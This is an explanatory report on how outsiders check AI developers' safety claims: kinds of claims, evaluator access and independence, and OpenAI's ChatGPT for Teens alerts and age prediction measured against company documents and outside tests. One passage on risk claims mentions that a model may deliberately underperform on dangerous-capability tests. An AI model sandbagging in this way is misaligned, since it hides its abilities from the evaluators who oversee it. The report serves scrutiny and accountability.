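# Independent verification of AI developers' published safety claims and features

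## What a safety claim says and what it takes to check one

Independent verification of an AI safety claim means checking, from outside the company that made it, whether the claim is true. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a product, model or practice protects people or keeps a risk low. The developer is the company that trains the model, which is the underlying AI system. The product is what customers use, such as a chatbot app that runs on the model. Some claims are about safety features, which are parts of a product that the company offers as protection, such as parental alerts, age prediction or a content filter. Others are about dangers that an ordinary customer would never notice, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

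Developers know far more about these matters than anyone else, and they profit from a reassuring answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders inspect company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains more rigorously than they inspect AI. They argue that more openness would solve only part of the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and many of the rest take an expert to interpret. At the time of their paper, most outside assessments still relied on public information and products.

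### Five kinds of claim

A statement that something is "safe" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

| What the developer claims | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | Parents can switch on alerts for a teenager's account | An ordinary account, in the countries and on the devices where the company offers the feature |
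| It works as described | Parents get an alert when the teenager writes about self-harm | Repeated trials in which the tester knows the right answer, with harmless messages among them |
| It improves what happens to users | Fewer teenagers come to harm | A comparison of what happened to people with and without the feature |
| A model's risk is below some level | The model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon | Tests of the model and its safeguards, plus an argument that leads from the results to the risk |
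| The company followed its own process | Staff finished the required tests before release | Dated internal records and interviews with the people who did the work |

One announcement can make several kinds of safety claim. A company that launches a chatbot for teenagers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens, may list an alert as a feature, describe what triggers it, and leave parents to conclude that their children will be safer.

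Whether a feature exists is the easiest thing to check, though even that isn't always easy. Customers can see a settings page, but if an age-prediction system changes the chatbot's answers without notice, they have to infer from those answers that it exists.

A detector's false-negative rate is the share of real cases it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a teenager in real danger, and the detector misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It then raises 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about seven in ten alerts go to parents whose child is fine, although the developer could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 2%. A tester who plays only teenagers in distress cannot measure the false-positive rate. Small samples also leave the false-negative rate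 uncertain. If a detector raises a correct alert in all 30 trials, it could still miss up to about 9.5% of real cases at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the trials resemble real cases.

A detector with very low error rates may still help nobody, because parents may ignore its alerts or the teenager may move to another app. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), distinguishes two relevant kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real use. Good trial results are relevant to a claim about outcomes only if the test has both, and even then someone has to check the outcomes themselves.

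Claims about a model's risk are even harder to check, because they are usually claims that something cannot happen. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to give it, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms for error to the evaluation as a whole, defining a false negative as a dangerous capability that the evaluators did not detect and a false positive as an overestimate of what the model can do.

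Testing a model cannot show whether a company followed its own process, because that depends on who did what and when. The answer is also less informative about safety than it may seem, since a company can follow a weak process exactly and release something dangerous, or skip a step and release something harmless.

### The documents in which claims appear

The developer writes all the main documents in which these claims appear. The launch post is the company blog post that announces a product or feature to customers and the press. The help page explains how to use the feature, so it is a natural place to look for conditions such as age limits or excluded countries. A model behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model to act, for example when a user mentions suicide, but it is not evidence that the model acts that way.

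A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders' findings often reach the public through the developer's summary in this document. A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much danger the developer's models pose. Anthropic, for instance, produced one in February 2026 and another in August. Both documents rest on the developer's safety framework, its published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. According to the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, eight companies had published such frameworks by February 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

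The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes a two-stage procedure as usual under a framework. Company staff first assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider can question the capability result, the strength of the safeguards, or the decision about remaining risk, and checking each requires different material.

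### Who can check, and with what access

The developer's own staff can see everything, but they work with colleagues who want to ship the product. A contractor comes from outside the company but is paid by it. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release by arrangement with the developers. Non-profits such as METR do similar work. Journalists mostly have the same access as any customer, plus whatever insiders will tell them. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, but only after somebody sues and on the matter in dispute.

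These checkers differ most in what they can see. A tester with access only to the public product does black-box testing, which means entering inputs and examining the outputs. This suits claims about features, because the tester uses the product as a user would. Claims about a model's underlying abilities are hard to check this way. Charnock and colleagues note that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics.

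Special model access addresses part of this. The developer may provide an unreleased version, or a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers that training produced. Definitions of these levels vary. Brundage and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as gray-box, while Charnock and colleagues allow it under black-box.

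Charnock and colleagues also distinguish a tester's access to the model from two other needs, information about the model and time to test it. They found that the time testers were given before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with deep access for four days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month, so "external experts tested the model" means very little unless the developer also says what the testers could see and for how long.

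Access to internal documents and staff matters most for checking claims about risk and process. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received, including a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded evaluator has even more access, with a workspace and equipment inside the company and use of its systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as letting outsiders watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

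### Tests, reviews and audits

People use "test", "review" and "audit" loosely, and a reader who confuses them can trust a claim too much. In a test, someone runs the product or model and records what it does. In a review, someone examines evidence that others produced and checks whether the conclusions follow from it. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check claims or practices against a stated standard.

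METR does both tests and reviews. In September 2026 it summarised its own evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, which was a test. In November it published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR called neither an audit, and it said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything.

Brundage and colleagues want audits, which they grade on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust. They also warn of an "expectations gap", familiar from finance, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor undertook to check. AI audits go out of date quickly because a company can change a model or the software around it within days, so they propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions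 change. UK AISI was more cautious in an older post on outside testing, judging the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

### Confirming the developer's work or testing the claim separately

An outsider who doubts a developer's conclusion can review the developer's work, or set it aside and test the claim by other means. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first approach confirmation and the second robustness.

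Confirmation takes three forms. In replication, the assessor reruns the developer's tests to see whether the results match. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether a biology quiz captures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the whole argument from results to conclusion and looks for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that reading documents has limits. Documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what is running, and a methodology review will not catch a bug that appears only when someone runs the test.

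In separate testing, the assessor chooses the methods, which can include open-ended evaluation or deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. The Forum argues that agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than repeating one method, and that a new method can expose a risk the developer never thought to test for. However, running different tests does not check whether the developer reported its own results correctly. The Forum also lists a third function, supplementation, in which outside specialists add expertise or working hours to the company's own assessment, which may improve the assessment but does not verify it.

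Whether outsiders run their own tests or review the developer's often depends on resources. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of each. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own evaluations, including a virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outsiders have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

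### What "independent" can mean

A checker's independence depends on at least three things: who pays it, who chooses the questions and who may publish the answers. An organisation can be independent in one of these respects without being independent in all of them.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

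The choice of questions gets less attention than the reviewer's pay, but it may matter more. An unpaid reviewer who may comment only on the tests the company selected can be a weaker check than a paid one who is free to examine anything. Brundage and colleagues write that when an assessment involves non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

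Arrangements for publishing findings differ sharply. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI released, assessors must get its written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require redactions for certain sensitive findings before a report is made public. These accounts can both be right, in which case how much the lack of a veto matters depends on what counts as sensitive.

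In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but these formal terms do not cover social ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, citing among other evidence METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Disclosing the ties does not remove them, though METR deserves some credit for doing so.

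Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, also applies to other evaluators. They depend on companies to let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Draft rules that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) analysed in April would specify that this covers model weights, the infrastructure that hosts them and every level of access that a company gives its own employees.

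## What the companies' own documents show

Because safety claims are published, outsiders can start checking them without access to the company. From the text, they can work out what the developer has committed to, under what conditions, and which numbers it has left out. They can also identify what a later test would have to find to prove the developer wrong, though they can't tell from reading alone whether the product works.

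### The launch post for ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It is a mode of ChatGPT with stricter content limits, more study tools and extra parental controls. Some statements in OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), would be easy to disprove if they were false, while others would be nearly impossible to disprove.

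| OpenAI's wording | What it commits OpenAI to | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who state an age of 13 to 17 are "automatically placed" in the teen version | A definite behaviour | One account, registered to a 15-year-old, that gets the adult version |
| The same happens "if our system estimates someone is under 18" | Acting on an estimate, however poor | An internal record of an estimate that had no effect |
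| Safeguards are "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content | An aim, with no stated amount | Proof that OpenAI never had the aim |
| Homework reminders "can recognize" an attempt to take a shortcut | Success at least once | A reminder that never appears |
| Parents "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations" | Some alerts, in cases that OpenAI chooses | A feature that sends no alerts at all |

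OpenAI also writes that parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Anyone with two accounts can check this in an evening. The sentence about estimated age cannot be tested this way, because it would still be true if the age predictor recognised only one teenager in a hundred.

Other sentences describe rules for the model. The behaviour specification for under-18s, which OpenAI updated for the launch, prohibits romantic talk, fostering emotional dependence and any hint that the chatbot has feelings. A chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old breaks the rule, but this does not make OpenAI's public statement false. The company's general promise of openness is also about intended behaviour. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which OpenAI published a month before the launch, lists four commitments, one of which is to be transparent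 "by setting clear expectations". The August post describes this as transparency about "how our systems should behave". Near the end, the post adds that OpenAI will measure and publish what it learns.

The closest thing to a claim about outcomes is OpenAI's statement that its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, which leads students through a problem step by step, showed "promising gains in student performance". OpenAI does not give the size of the gains, and it makes no comparable claim that fewer teenagers come to harm.

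The launch post uses the phrase "limited high-risk situations" without giving an error rate, though it could have included one. The cautious wording isn't necessarily evasive, since every detector misses some cases and a promise to catch them all would be false.

### The one-hour alert

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, made the company's most specific promise about alerts in an interview for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. She said that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it, and that "we aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt". She later told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to do this. The launch post does not include the promise.

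A tester can time this from when the teenager's account sends the message to when the parent's phone receives the alert. The word "aim" makes the result harder to judge, because one alert that takes three hours does not refute an aim. Jonas also did not say what share of alerts should arrive on time, so OpenAI could still say that it aims for an hour if half of them arrived late.

OpenAI's written instructions for parents promise less than the television interview, which gave viewers reason to expect an alert within the hour. On its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT "may notify you in limited situations", that alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and that they may not identify every concern. The page doesn't state how soon an alert will arrive.

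The help page also contains conditions that affect how a fair test must work:

- After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, it may take up to a few hours before OpenAI can send any alert. A tester who links two accounts and writes about suicide ten minutes later could record a failure that OpenAI had warned of.
- Alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and programming.
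- Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. If the teenager does it, the parent receives a notice.
- An alert names the type of concern and contains no part of the conversation, so the parent cannot judge whether the alert was correct.

OpenAI's statements don't make clear who reviews flagged content or what triggers an eating-disorder alert. Jonas said full-time employees review all flagged content. According to the help page, "specially trained reviewers" handle self-harm and disordered eating, and the process may differ when OpenAI shuts down an account over violence. These could be the same people, but a parent can't tell. The help page describes the trigger for eating-disorder alerts as behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. When Engadget asked for examples, OpenAI answered only that any conversation suggesting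 possible "serious self-harm" could lead to an alert. A teenager who asks how to hide skipped meals fits the first description but perhaps not the second.

There is a larger gap between what OpenAI says about teenagers in general and what it offers those without a linked parent. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as saying the company aims to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". But OpenAI confirmed to Engadget that it sends alerts only to parents with linked accounts, and it did not explain what it does when an unlinked teenager's messages about eating disorders are flagged. For unlinked teenagers, the claim of safety depends on how the chatbot answers and whether OpenAI can recognise that they are teenagers.

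### The missing numbers

On the day of the launch, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses technology for families, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. It lists questions OpenAI had left unanswered, including how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked Engadget's readers to also consider how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

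These numbers are more useful together than separately. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 teenagers using ChatGPT are in serious danger, and 10% of them have linked accounts. If the detector flags 80% of the linked cases and reviewers approve 90% of those flags, parents receive 72 alerts. A perfect detector would raise the total to only 90, while doubling the share of linked families would raise it to 144. Even a very low error rate would therefore be a poor guide to how many families the feature protects. Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

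Golin also wanted OpenAI to try the alerts on a smaller group first and see whether teenagers were better off. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, was more favourable, because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents with eating disorders relies on their families. That is a good reason to think telling parents could help, but it is less relevant to whether this alert does, because the alert gives parents a few links without the therapist who coaches them during treatment.

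In its July post, OpenAI reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, and that 18 million people a week use its interactive mathematics and science features. It gave no corresponding numbers for alerts or age prediction. Publishing the overall miss rate or the median delay probably wouldn't help teenagers avoid detection, though keeping the exact signals that trigger a detector secret is defensible because teenagers could use them to avoid it.

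In response to the criticism, OpenAI told Engadget that it wants to connect users with real-world support and will keep testing and strengthening the protections with experts, families and young people.

### Why "we predict age" tells a parent little

OpenAI does not check the age of everyone who signs up. It began introducing age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used: how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user stated. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure. It concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate in either document.

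An invented example shows what that omission hides. Of 1,000,000 accounts, 10% belong to teenagers. A predictor catches 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 20,000 teenagers and moves 45,000 adults into the teen version along with the 80,000 teenagers it caught, so 64% of the accounts it moves are teenagers'. The developer can also make the same predictor more or less willing to flag people, with results like these:

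| Invented setting | Teenagers caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Teenagers missed | Adults moved | Teenagers' share of moved accounts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 50% | 1% | 50,000 | 9,000 | 85% | 94.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 20,000 | 45,000 | 64% | 93.5% |
| Quick to flag | 95% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 41% | 86.0% |

A developer could truthfully write "we predict age" under any of these settings, although one of them misses ten times as many teenagers as another. Publishing a single accuracy figure could mislead readers even more. A predictor that called everybody an adult would be 90% accurate, and the reluctant setting, which has the highest accuracy in the table, misses half of all teenagers.

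Even the share of teenagers caught can mislead, depending on which teenagers the developer counts. Those who give their real age go into the teen version without any prediction. If half of the 100,000 teenagers in the example did so, and the developer included them in its 80%, it would have caught 30,000 of the other 50,000, or 60%. A parent whose child signed up with a false birth date needs that lower figure, though it is still an average over teenagers who behave in very different ways.

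One error rate has become public, though not in a document from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, at one point, the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof, both of which could be true with a 12% miss rate. The figure is hard to use because it comes without the rate at which the system classified adults as minors, and OpenAI may have changed the predictor since.

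The system also misclassifies adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version. Their complaints show that false positives exist but not how common they are, because adults who were classified correctly have no reason to complain. In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, using a selfie and an outside verification company called Persona. But on its help page, OpenAI warns that verification is not available to every account, though adults whom an updated prediction has moved can use it at any time. It also says that Persona may ask for a government ID. In the middle setting of the invented example, 45,000 adults would have to choose between submitting a photograph and staying in the teen version.

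### The scores OpenAI did publish

The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), is more informative than the launch post. Dated twelve days before the teen launch, it contains the company's first separate test results for under-18 standards. OpenAI scored how well the model followed its rules for teenagers on some of the most difficult examples from real use, with 1 as the best possible score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.971 on sexual content, 0.921 on emotional reliance, 0.872 on gore and 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Its lowest score was 0.808 on eating disorders, and OpenAI then added parental alerts for that subject.

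OpenAI warns that the test concentrates on hard cases and does not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use, so the score does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles one in five conversations about eating disorders. OpenAI also says that it runs its evaluations of disallowed content on the model alone, without the product's extra safeguards. The finished product could therefore do better than the model did on the test. The results are most useful for comparing models on the same questions.

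The eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 for the model that ChatGPT used in June to 0.808, but this apparently large improvement may not be statistically significant. OpenAI describes "gains" in two other categories, then says it observed no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. If that also applies to eating disorders, the test was probably small, because in a simple comparison of two independent samples of equal size, a difference that large becomes significant at about 50 cases per model.

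In the system card, OpenAI also reports a less favorable result from a test in which another AI system played a difficult user through long conversations. OpenAI measured the share of the model's replies that complied with its policies. On self-harm, that share fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI adds that it saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and that it would investigate the discrepancy. The test was not specific to teenagers, but long conversations about self-harm are among the situations that parents worry about most. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but few parents will look for it in a system card, and in the launch post OpenAI refers readers to the under-18 results without mentioning the decline.

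### How Meta describes a similar feature

Meta had announced its own alerts a month earlier, for parents whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the alerts were live for parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Meta promised them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of the year, which anyone can check on 1 January.

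Meta also reports that it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services the previous year because of posts on Facebook and Instagram that suggested a credible risk of suicide. The figure shows that Meta has an established procedure for such cases, but it covers posts, not conversations with a chatbot. Readers also can't tell from it how many referrals were justified or how many people in danger Meta missed. For Meta AI, the company writes that it is still "building the ability" to contact emergency services.

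The two companies describe similar systems but seem to set different thresholds for alerts. Good Morning America reports that Meta built a dedicated AI system to find high-risk conversations and that a person reviews each one it flags before an alert goes out. Meta says that when a teenager's intent is unclear it will "err on the side of caution", which suggests that it would rather send a needless alert than miss a real case. OpenAI's phrase "limited high-risk situations" suggests a higher threshold. A parent choosing between the products might reasonably expect more false alarms from Meta and more missed cases from OpenAI, but this is a guess based on wording, and the two companies' error rates could be identical.

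### Grading companies on what they disclose

To learn whether one announcement's omissions are normal for the industry, someone has to ask many companies the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, is the most recent large attempt to do this and covers nine developers.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public material, including system cards and research papers, and the institute sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts then graded each area against absolute standards, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an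 A is 4 points and an F is 0.

| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
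| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies scored higher on information sharing than on risk assessment, so a reader who took openness about safety as a sign of good risk assessment would overrate all three. Existential safety was the weakest area, where the best grade was a D+.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Without numerical thresholds, developers interpret their own results. For example, if a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to someone making a weapon, the developer decides what is meaningful, possibly after seeing the test results. If the framework instead specified how far a novice's success rate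 had to rise, an outsider with the same results could judge whether the threshold had been met. The developer might still choose a bad threshold, but couldn't quietly reinterpret it.

A separate weakness is the lack of independent authority to stop a release. The institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds are in effect optional.

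Reading company documents works best for comparing a company's promises over time, because the wording is what is being checked. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". There is a case for such conditions, since a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival, but that is a reason to have made a different promise from the start. Anyone who relied on the old promise should know that it no longer holds.

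The index also tracks whether companies take part in voluntary schemes, such as the commitments developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the G7's reporting process. The institute compares companies' statements with their public conduct as well. It concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This goes beyond checking documents against each other, but lobbying against a safety bill is only indirect evidence about the safety of a chatbot.

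The five companies that answered the institute's survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five in the ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But the survey also gave the graders evidence about these five that they lacked about the others, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond, so the survey alone could account for their order.

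Other small differences look bigger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers agreed or one harsh reviewer caused the drop. The institute is also an advocacy group, and some indicators reflect its policy views. Companies earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for their stance on safety regulation. Someone who disagrees with those views could accept all of the institute's evidence and still rank the companies differently.

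The index mostly grades what companies have written, which is a more serious limitation. It does include some evidence of behaviour, such as scores on public safety benchmarks and a review of major incidents. On the other indicators, a company that does careful work and describes it briefly can score lower than one that does ordinary work and describes it at length. The index also does not cover ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched eleven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and none of the 37 indicators measures how long a parent waits for an alert.

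## A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's testing arm used trial accounts to check the alerts and most of the other new features. It published its findings in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October 2026, seven weeks after the launch. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. OpenAI disputes the method and several of the findings.

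### How the institute tested it

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode and ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each period. Much of this was persona testing, in which the tester plays a defined user, such as a 13-year-old in distress.

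The largest set consisted of 390 different prompts about mental health. Before any testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so ChatGPT's answers could not influence that judgment. Testers recorded whether each answer named a crisis hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of four clinicians judged the quality of the answers separately.

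Testers mostly left the settings at their defaults and worked from the San Francisco Bay Area. They did not test voice mode, image generation or group chats. OpenAI saw a draft before publication, and the institute made factual corrections but gave the company no say over the findings.

### No alerts on new accounts

For the alert test, the institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. Testers played four teenagers: a 14-year-old who wants to end her life, a 13-year-old who cuts herself, a 17-year-old who is restricting her food after residential treatment, and a 16-year-old who purges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent's account received an alert, either within the hour OpenAI aims for or later.

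Zero alerts in 13 conversations is compatible with a true alert rate as high as one in five for such conversations. If each conversation independently had a chance *p* of producing an alert, the probability of no alerts would be (1 − *p*)^13, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 21%. But the 13 trials weren't fully independent, because they shared four scripts. If the detector always caught or always missed a given script, the test amounted to four trials, and the limit rises to about 53%.

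Alerts did arrive on two accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, that testers used for the longer set of crisis prompts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that the psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the other account, including 251 that the psychiatrists had marked. The parent received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

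The test produced four alerts from 792 marked prompts. This is not a miss rate of 99.5%, because OpenAI offers alerts on only some of the subjects tested, and a parent who already knows about the danger does not need 250 more alerts. The two alerts sent after the launch arrived much faster than the two sent before it, but two are too few to establish a trend. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to tell whether the danger is recent.

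The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on how much distress an account has shown over time, not on how severe a message is. Its evidence also fits other explanations. The post-launch account that produced alerts was paid, while the new accounts were free. The paid account also sent hundreds of crisis messages, so a detector that judged each message separately would have had many more chances to raise an alert. If such a detector raised alerts at the rate seen on that account, 2 per 251 marked prompts, and 13 new accounts each sent 20 of those prompts, the chance of no alerts from any of the 13 would be about one in eight. The real chance is probably lower, because the personas' messages were more explicit than many of the standard prompts.

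The date of one alert is also hard to reconcile with the institute's theory. Testers received the suicide alert on 28 August, the fourth day of the second window. Unless they had used that account before the window opened, it had less than a week of history.

To test the theory, the institute would need to compare accounts that had been linked for the same length of time and differed only in what the teenager had discussed before. The institute warns that someone with months of homework chats may be no better protected than a new user, but it reports no test of such an account.

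### The three-hour delay

OpenAI's main objection is that the testers started too soon. When it reviewed the draft, it told the institute that alerts can't go out until about three hours after a parent's and a teenager's accounts are linked. The institute then checked its test accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It published this finding in an editorial note, without giving the number in each group, and stood by its interpretation.

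The testers could not have learned about the delay from OpenAI's pre-launch instructions. The 1 August version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, said that alerts were on by default once accounts were linked and mentioned no waiting time. According to the institute, OpenAI added the requirement after raising it in the review. The 28 October version includes the sentence about "up to a few hours".

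In public, OpenAI applied the objection more widely. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. That may be true of the alert test but cannot be true of the whole assessment, because most of the 4,000 prompts had nothing to do with alerts, and the account with 990 prompts ran for several weeks.

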